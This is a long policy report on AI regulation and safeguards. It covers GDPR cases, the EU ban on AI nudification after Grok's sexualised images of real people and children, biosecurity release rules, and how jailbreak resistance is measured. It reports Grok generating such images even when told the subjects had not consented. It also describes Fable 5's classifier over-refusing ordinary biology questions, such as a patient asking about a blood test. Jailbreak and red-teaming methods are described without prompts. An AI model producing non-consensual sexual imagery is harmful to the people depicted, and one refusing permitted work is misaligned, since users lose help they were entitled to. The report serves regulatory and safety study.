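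The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Garante (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The regulator found, among other things, that OpenAI hadn't reported the breach to it, hadn't identified a legal basis before it started training and hadn't set up age checks. None of the violations it punished was about false outputs, so the decision didn't settle whether blocking them is enough.

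In March 2025, a court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads cases that affect several countries. Ireland's regulator took that role for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian regulator formally opened its case. The court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland.

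The Italian regulator had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which said the problem of changing establishments "mainly" concerned continuing violations. The court read "mainly" to mean that completed violations could be covered too. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an academic commentary, finds this reading unpersuasive. It calls the Italian fine the only one imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI service, and warns that the ruling leaves a gap in enforcement for that period. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no other European regulator has published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

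The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma pointed out that the GDPR lets any national regulator concerned take temporary measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. A regulator outside Ireland could therefore probably still impose another temporary halt on a chatbot in its own country, but the Irish regulator would normally decide the company's long-term obligations.

### A proposal to let blocking replace removal

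In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one of them, information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely way to identify the person, even if another company could. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar approach to pseudonymised data that September. Under such a rule, a business that uses a model only through a well-filtered service might argue that, for it, the model contains no personal data. The developer would find that harder to argue because it can access the parameters and remove the filter.

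Another proposed change would add an exception to the GDPR for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in a model despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, as retraining a large model often would, the developer could instead protect the data from disclosure and from use in outputs. The exception wouldn't settle either of noyb's complaints, because they concern a date of birth and a criminal conviction, which aren't on the GDPR's list of sensitive categories.

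## When are image generators allowed only if they block sexual images of real people?

The EU has the clearest rule. Since 2 December 2026, its ban has allowed a general-purpose image generator to be offered only if it has adequate safeguards against sexual images of real people. Indonesia set a looser condition for one chatbot, Grok, which it blocked and later readmitted in return for written promises. The UK's Online Safety Act has no such condition, because it mainly regulates the platforms where people see such images.

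### What Grok did and what xAI changed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, which has an account on his social network, X. Around the turn of the year, people used that account to digitally undress people in photographs and share the results. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, said Grok had produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented.

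The scale is harder to establish. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to thousands of nude images but doesn't say who counted them. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok from 25 December onwards. A study of tweets misses anything people made in private conversations with the chatbot.

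On 14 January, xAI announced that it had restricted image editing for all Grok users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). The company also used geo-blocking, which switches off a function for users in particular countries. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes reports that the safeguards were still failing on 15 January. It also notes a statement about "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, or jailbreaking.

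Jailbreaking can't explain all of the failures, because some users didn't disguise their requests. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects hadn't consented.

### Blocked until the safeguards improved

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January, before any other country. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January, just as xAI was introducing its new restrictions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, writes that the authorities presented these blocks as conditional, to be lifted only once X and xAI had shown that they complied with local law and had put stronger preventive measures in place.

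Indonesia's communications ministry conditionally let Grok back on 1 February, after X sent the minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents, according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring online services, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry can review the arrangement at any time (VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*), and it warned that it could block Grok again after further violations (Digital Watch's *Grok returns to Indonesia as X agrees to tightened oversight*).

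So Indonesia restored access to Grok based on promised safeguards. There is less evidence that the other two countries did the same. Particle.news' *Indonesia Restores Access to Grok on Conditional Basis After X Pledges Safeguards*, a news aggregator's summary, says both lifted their bans before Indonesia did, but it gives no terms for either.

Indonesia's terms, like those on which Fable 5 returned in the United States, include no published blocking rate. But Indonesia did say that the problem was the model's outputs, so X knew what it had to fix.

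### The investigations of X

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a platform must use "proportionate measures" to prevent people from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and must take such material down swiftly once it knows about it. Making Grok refuse to make such images is an obvious measure, but X could also detect and remove them after Grok has made them.

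The Act also leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover images made with the standalone Grok service, so Ofcom can't investigate that service for producing illegal images (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom can therefore hold a picture against X if Grok posts it on the network, but has no power over the same picture if somebody makes it in Grok's own app and keeps it.

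According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice*, its researchers studied X and Grok in February and March using their own accounts. The case is still open, but Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content on 14 October, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography meant only for adults. Ofcom made no finding on the duties it set aside and may return to them. As of that date, it had not issued a provisional decision, but it planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

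The European Commission and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened their own inquiries in early 2026. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the European Commission is relying on the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms such as X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. The Irish inquiry concerns general duties under data protection law. Neither law expressly makes blocking sexual images of real people a condition of offering an image generator.

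### How the EU ban came about

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament treated the ban as non-negotiable because of Grok (The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*). Parliament approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

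The digital rights network EDRi complains in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, since the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The hurry has left a gap in the official guidance. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans.

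### What the ban covers

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the final text, which adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that, without explicit consent, shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

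The first prohibition is narrower than the public debate might suggest. The recitals, which explain how to read the law, list the intimate parts as genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, or an edited photograph that puts a colleague in an ordinary swimsuit, even if she finds it humiliating. It does cover a believable naked body in an absurd setting, because only the person has to look realistic. This rule might therefore allow a generator to produce some of the "sexualised" images that Reuters obtained from Grok.

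If a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks to see her naked, the software can't determine from the picture whether she agreed or whether she is the user. Unless the company builds a system for verifying consent, the safe course is to refuse every such request, including those from people who want pictures of themselves.

### The safeguards exception, piece by piece

The safeguards exception, in paragraph 1a, applies to both prohibitions. It protects the provider, EU law's term for the company that puts a system on the market, unless the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.

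A provider may offer an app intended for making nude pictures of consenting adults, but the European Union's legislators expect it to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

The forbidden material can be a "reasonably foreseeable" outcome of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. A button for editing uploaded photographs makes misuse much easier to foresee. "Reproducible" is less clear, because the text doesn't specify a required success rate. If a prompt works once in 200 attempts, a user with a simple script can still get the image repeatedly. That probably should count as reproducible, since the word more naturally means that somebody can repeat the result than that every attempt succeeds.

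The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" doesn't let a provider dismiss ordinary jailbreaks, because typing a clever prompt doesn't modify the model. Retraining an open-weight model on pornography probably is a significant modification. It's harder to classify a small add-on that a stranger has already trained and a user can download and install in a few minutes. Making the add-on took technical work but using it takes almost none, and the text leaves unclear whose effort matters.

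**"Reasonable and adequate."** Under the recitals, measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. But Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it, which sounds stricter. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override it, so a provider that only reduces the number of forbidden images takes a risk if it relies on "sufficiently reduce".

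A company that runs its generator through a website could meet part of its duty to correct misuse by monitoring for it and giving people a way to report it. If the company launched with a good filter but then ignored complaints, it could lose the exception even if its software stayed the same.

### Who enforces the ban

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group made both, as well as systems embedded in the largest online platforms. Grok appears to fit both categories. The Office can order a company to give it access to a system and can fine the company. It can also accept commitments from the company, make them binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them. This is close to what Indonesia did, but the company has more protection because it sees the Office's preliminary findings and case file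 before a decision and can challenge a fine in court.

National authorities are responsible for many of the smaller services, but in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement, The Brussels Times reports. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the safeguards exception can't explain why these sites were still online, because their purpose is to undress people in images.

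### Testing a safeguard when the failure is a crime

Testers normally measure how often a filter fails by attacking it many times and counting the failures. When the filter is meant to block child sexual abuse material, each failure may create an illegal image, so the tester risks committing an offence.

More thorough testing is more likely to produce illegal images. If a filter fails on average once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and each failure produces an illegal image. Stopping after the first failure limits the number of illegal images but gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

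Developers can partly avoid the problem by running the text filter without the image generator. They can also search the training data for known abuse images, or check whether the model can produce both adult nudity and realistic children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. None of these methods shows whether the complete system would produce the image. Testing for adult material is simpler, because developers can use photographs of volunteers who have given explicit consent.

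The EU AI Act's ban in point (bb) doesn't apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a legitimate reason to handle the material. According to the recitals, this exemption covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, if the aim is to assess compliance with the ban. But it exempts testers only from the AI Act's ban. It doesn't create a defence in a country whose criminal law lacks one, so a test that is lawful in one member state could lead to prosecution in another.

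In November 2025, the UK government proposed a more direct solution in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise testers, such as AI developers and child protection organisations, to check whether models can produce abuse material. The testers would not commit an offence by doing so. Authorisation gives a tester more certainty than a defence, which the tester might have to prove in court after an arrest. But an independent researcher without authorisation still couldn't check a company's claims without legal risk.

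### What one successful evasion would mean

Suppose a user finds a prompt that makes an image generator produce a naked picture of a real woman, which it normally refuses to do. Under the EU ban, that one picture matters mainly as a warning to the provider. Once somebody reports the prompt, the provider has to correct the problem, and if the same prompt still works a month later, the outcome is clearly reproducible. The ban may not apply to the user, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. In that case, only criminal law would cover what the user did.

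In the UK, the result would depend on where the picture appeared. If it appeared on X, Ofcom would consider whether X's preventive measures were proportionate and how quickly X removed the picture after learning of it. Ofcom would have a weak case over a single image that X took down within the hour.

Indonesia's warning about further violations is the strictest as written, because a single picture could count as a violation. The ministry would probably tolerate an isolated failure, since it readmitted Grok on the basis of a plan, not a guarantee. But it has discretion to decide otherwise, and X would then have no published standard to cite.

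## Do biosecurity rules make release depend on refusals?

Biosecurity rules make a model's release depend on its refusals only indirectly. No law in the EU, California or New York lists biology questions that an AI model must refuse. The EU comes closest to making release depend on refusals. It requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risk that someone uses them for a biological attack, and the European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model that is still too dangerous. California requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. Neither state expressly forbids releasing a model with weak safeguards.

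Developers have set the strictest limits on biology answers. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5, although no biosecurity law required this.

| Instrument | Binding? | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Developers must reduce serious risks, and the Commission can make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Only on those who sign, as a way to comply with the Act | Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable |
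| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Companies' own policies | No, but state law can punish a company for breaking its published plan | Each company decides what a model needs before release |

### What the EU asks of the most advanced models

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must test them, including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under *Recital 114*, the testing should happen particularly before a model first goes on the market. Article 55 doesn't mention refusals or specify how much risk may remain.

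Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a group of independent experts, led the drafting of a much more detailed Safety and Security chapter for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They assumed the chapter would matter to only about 5 to 15 companies. As with the Code's copyright chapter, signing is voluntary and following the chapter isn't conclusive proof of compliance. But companies that don't sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code and Meta didn't. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask the others for more information.

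**Setting the acceptable risk.** Signatories must always assess the risk that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They work out how this could happen, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They then compare the result with "systemic risk tiers" that they define themselves. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company might set one tier for a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and a higher tier for a model that could help an expert design a new weapon.

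The company has to describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require and explain why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong. For example, the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, or users may find a way around the safeguards. "Safety margin" here doesn't refer to the band of harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block.

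Because companies define their own tiers, a company that wants to release a model can choose lenient ones. It would have to justify them to the Commission's AI Office, but the chapter sets no number that the AI Office could hold the company to.

**Showing that safeguards survive attack.** Safeguards have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter's examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals. How the company releases the model also matters, because trained refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model if anyone who downloads it can train them away.

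The chapter lists refusal training and output filters only as examples of suitable safeguards. The list also includes cleaning the training data and limiting access to vetted users, so a company could in principle comply with a model that refuses nothing. But it's hard to see how a public chatbot with dangerous knowledge of biology could comply without refusing some requests.

Before release, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Among other things, the report has to include:

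- the topics on which the model should refuse instructions
- each safeguard, how it meets the robustness requirement and what its limitations are
- a comparison of the risk with the safeguards working and the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the reasons the company considers the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

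The last item could turn a one-time check into a continuing condition. If a company writes that its reasoning depends on nobody finding a universal jailbreak for biology, it must reassess the risk and update the report if someone finds one. If the company describes what its reasoning depends on only vaguely, the AI Office has less basis for requiring an update.

The chapter also normally requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies usually can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

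Signatories promise to release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they don't, or foresee that they soon won't, they must add safeguards and reassess the model. In the meantime, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". This is a condition of release, but the company itself decides whether it has met it. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve its report, which can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

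A single jailbreak doesn't automatically mean that a model has to come off the market. The company has a "reasonable" time to update its report after learning of a problem, and it must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months if those models have changed. It must report a serious incident within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days if the model was involved in serious harm to someone's health. A jailbreak that produces dangerous advice but harms nobody would more likely count as a "near miss", which can require a new assessment but has no deadline of its own.

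### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (the EU AI Act's *Article 101*). Under the EU AI Act's *Article 93*, it can also "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that ignores the request.

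Article 93 also lets the Commission make a company's commitments binding, as it can when it enforces the ban on sexual images. A company's promise to keep a biology classifier at a certain strength could therefore become a legal condition for that company, although no company is known to have made such a promise.

So far, the European Commission has mostly asked questions. It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall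 AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The threat would be more credible if the Commission had more staff to carry it out. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100. A team of 36 can't repeat every company's biology tests, so it will have to rely heavily on what the companies report.

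### California requires a plan

The June executive order and the September Joint Commitment, both US federal measures, are voluntary, so the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

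*California SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon but excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models, so the law takes some account of uplift.

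The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy it. But the law doesn't set the danger level or require the company to cancel a release if the review finds the safeguards weak. A company could satisfy the law with a framework that allowed release with weak safeguards, as long as it described its approach honestly.

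A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish a "system card", a document about a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a system card with this information satisfies the requirement.

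Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As in the EU, they usually don't have to report a jailbreak that leads to no harm. The office must also let the public report incidents. From 2027, it will publish anonymised annual summaries, according to DLA Piper (2025).

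Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 0.2% of revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. The law makes more sense as a way to gather information than as a deterrent. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and uses that evidence to inform later policy.

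### The release ban that New York dropped

New York nearly went further with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model, and would have banned deployment if it created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, including from a biological weapon. A company could therefore have broken the law by releasing a model with inadequate refusals, even if nobody had misused it yet.

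Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the ban with duties that closely follow California's.

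Hochul's objection has some force, because the ban didn't define "unreasonable" and a developer might have learned only in court that its safeguards weren't good enough. But legislators could have fixed this by defining the term or letting a regulator define it. Instead, they removed the only provision that would have made adequate safeguards a legal condition of release anywhere in the United States.

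The final act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. But the act does not require third-party audits (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

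New York's law could become stricter over time. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office might require more detail about how companies test their safeguards, but it probably couldn't bring back the release ban by itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

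These laws let companies set the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both test how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and plan stronger safeguards for models that reach a certain level of capability.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' 2025 policies, including the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework set a "High" threshold at meaningful help for a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, and required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before OpenAI deployed a model that reached it. OpenAI measured this help against the tools available in 2021, so an answer could still count as meaningful help even if a competitor had carelessly released a model that gave the same answer. But OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released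 a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so a competitor's release could still lead OpenAI to weaken them.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised that a model past the policy's biological threshold wouldn't go on general release until its safeguards met a set standard. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a looser policy based on published safety goals and regular risk reports, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might take the lead. That argument may be right, but the change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary condition when it becomes burdensome.

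Anthropic still uses two biological thresholds, a lower one for known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the kind of tests used to make this judgment would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If they didn't, Anthropic could release a model before it knew that the model needed stronger safeguards.

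### How Fable 5's biology block worked

Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 is the clearest case of a company making release depend on refusals. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Dangerous requests are hard to recognise because legitimate research can look similar. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

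Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost everything to do with biology. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In its launch announcement, Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but admitted that they were stricter than ideal. People could use Fable 5 sooner for other subjects, but a patient who wanted help understanding a blood test got only the weaker fallback model.

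On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the block after rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should stop, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research. A separate programme gives verified life scientists more permissive versions of some other Claude models.

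The 85% figure measures convenience rather than safety, since a classifier that had stopped working would have scored even higher. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the post doesn't include the rate at which it catches them.

No US law required Anthropic to get permission for the change. Under the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, the company had to reassess the model and finish updating its report before making the change available only if the change materially undermined its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a more precise classifier leaves the risk unchanged. The AI Office could ask for the test results behind that argument, but the public has no right to request them.

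### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company's safety policy can become legally enforceable when a disclosure law requires the company to publish it. Suppose a large developer promises in its California framework to test its biology classifier against jailbreaks before every release, then skips the tests to meet a launch date but writes in its system card that it followed the framework.

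Skipping the tests violates SB 53 because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. The system card is a second violation because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The company could face up to $2 million in penalties, even if the classifier worked perfectly and nobody misused the model.

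If the developer ran the tests properly and reported the results honestly, but a user got past the classifier the next day, the developer probably hasn't broken the law. It did what its framework promised, and SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer might break the law later if its framework also promised to fix such failures and it doesn't fix them.

The developer can also protect itself by promising less. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore encourages companies to write vague frameworks, since a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to block a certain share of attacks. From 2027, New York can seek penalties for false statements too, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education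 (RAISE)*.

### How much does AI help someone with no training?

The case for all these safeguards depends on whether models help people do dangerous biology. Models do very well on written biology tests, but these don't measure whether a beginner can carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, the largest public one of its kind.

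In the summer of 2025, researchers asked 153 novices to carry out a set of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. Comparing the groups measured uplift, meaning any improvement from using AI over the internet alone. The researchers registered their methods in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, completing a core set of tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the set, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, which was only four or five people in each. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from a moderate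 reduction to more than double.

The result is reassuring about novices and mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out an important effect. So few people finished the work that the trial was likely to detect only a large improvement. With groups of this size, AI would have had to raise the completion rate to roughly 22%, more than triple the internet group's rate, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a small real increase could matter if many people had access to the model.

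The trial also didn't test the people who worry Anthropic most. Its August post is about sophisticated actors, including state weapons programmes, who already have training and equipment. They might gain much more from a model's advice than a beginner who struggles with basic laboratory technique. Fable 5 is also a later, stronger model, and Anthropic says it outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The two findings are therefore compatible, but Anthropic's is harder for outsiders to check because the post doesn't describe the tests behind it.

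Trials like this are too slow to help decide whether a company may release a particular model. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the laboratory work ended, and Fable 5 came out four months later. A regulator who waited for equally good evidence about each new model would usually get it after the developer had replaced that model. For now, release decisions have to rely on quicker tests, most of which developers run themselves.

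## How well do refusal safeguards hold up, and how is that measured?

The best refusal safeguards of 2026 stop nearly all common jailbreaks, but experts have broken some leading systems within a working day. How strong a safeguard looks also depends heavily on the test used.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, looked weak in one test and strong in another. In June, Anthropic published results for an automated attacker that tried to make its models carry out simple hacking tasks. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. A few weeks later FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tried 1,500 jailbreaks on the same model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that none of them worked reliably in any of five fields, including hacking. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try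 something else whenever the model blocked it, while FAR.AI wrote its prompts in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's answers.

### What testers measure

The attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, means little unless you know how good the attacks were. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of jailbreak attempts against an Anthropic model with no safety training, and only about 16% succeeded. The attackers had probably disguised their questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for the same thing. Safety training cut the rate to 14%, and adding classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Most of the attacks would have failed without these safeguards, so saying they blocked 99.5% of attacks would overstate their effect. They stopped about 97% of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model.

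Another measure is how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a determined attacker faces, because the expert can learn from each refusal. But the figure often depends on one or two people, and it measures only the time needed to find the jailbreak, which someone else may then be able to use in minutes.

Testers also have to judge the quality of answers that get past the safeguards, since these can be vague or wrong. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safeguards to list the details a full answer would contain, then had another model check how many of those details appeared in the jailbroken answer.

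Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another, not much better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Developers can't count on this effect, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

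Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks rates each jailbreak on four things: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would presumably get that rating. An attack success rate would count that technique the same as a jailbreak that helped someone shut down a power grid.

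A safeguard that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also need to report the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests the safeguard blocks. The amount of computing a safeguard uses matters too, because a company has to run its classifiers on a huge number of harmless messages.

### Anthropic's classifier trials

The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers". The company writes plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block, has a model generate examples of both, and trains classifiers on them. Trials of this method cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well it would block outputs containing song lyrics or personal data.

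For the first trial, published in January 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded Claude model, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the model, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions, and only by combining several jailbreaks.

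But that system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too impractical to use as a product. Anthropic then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

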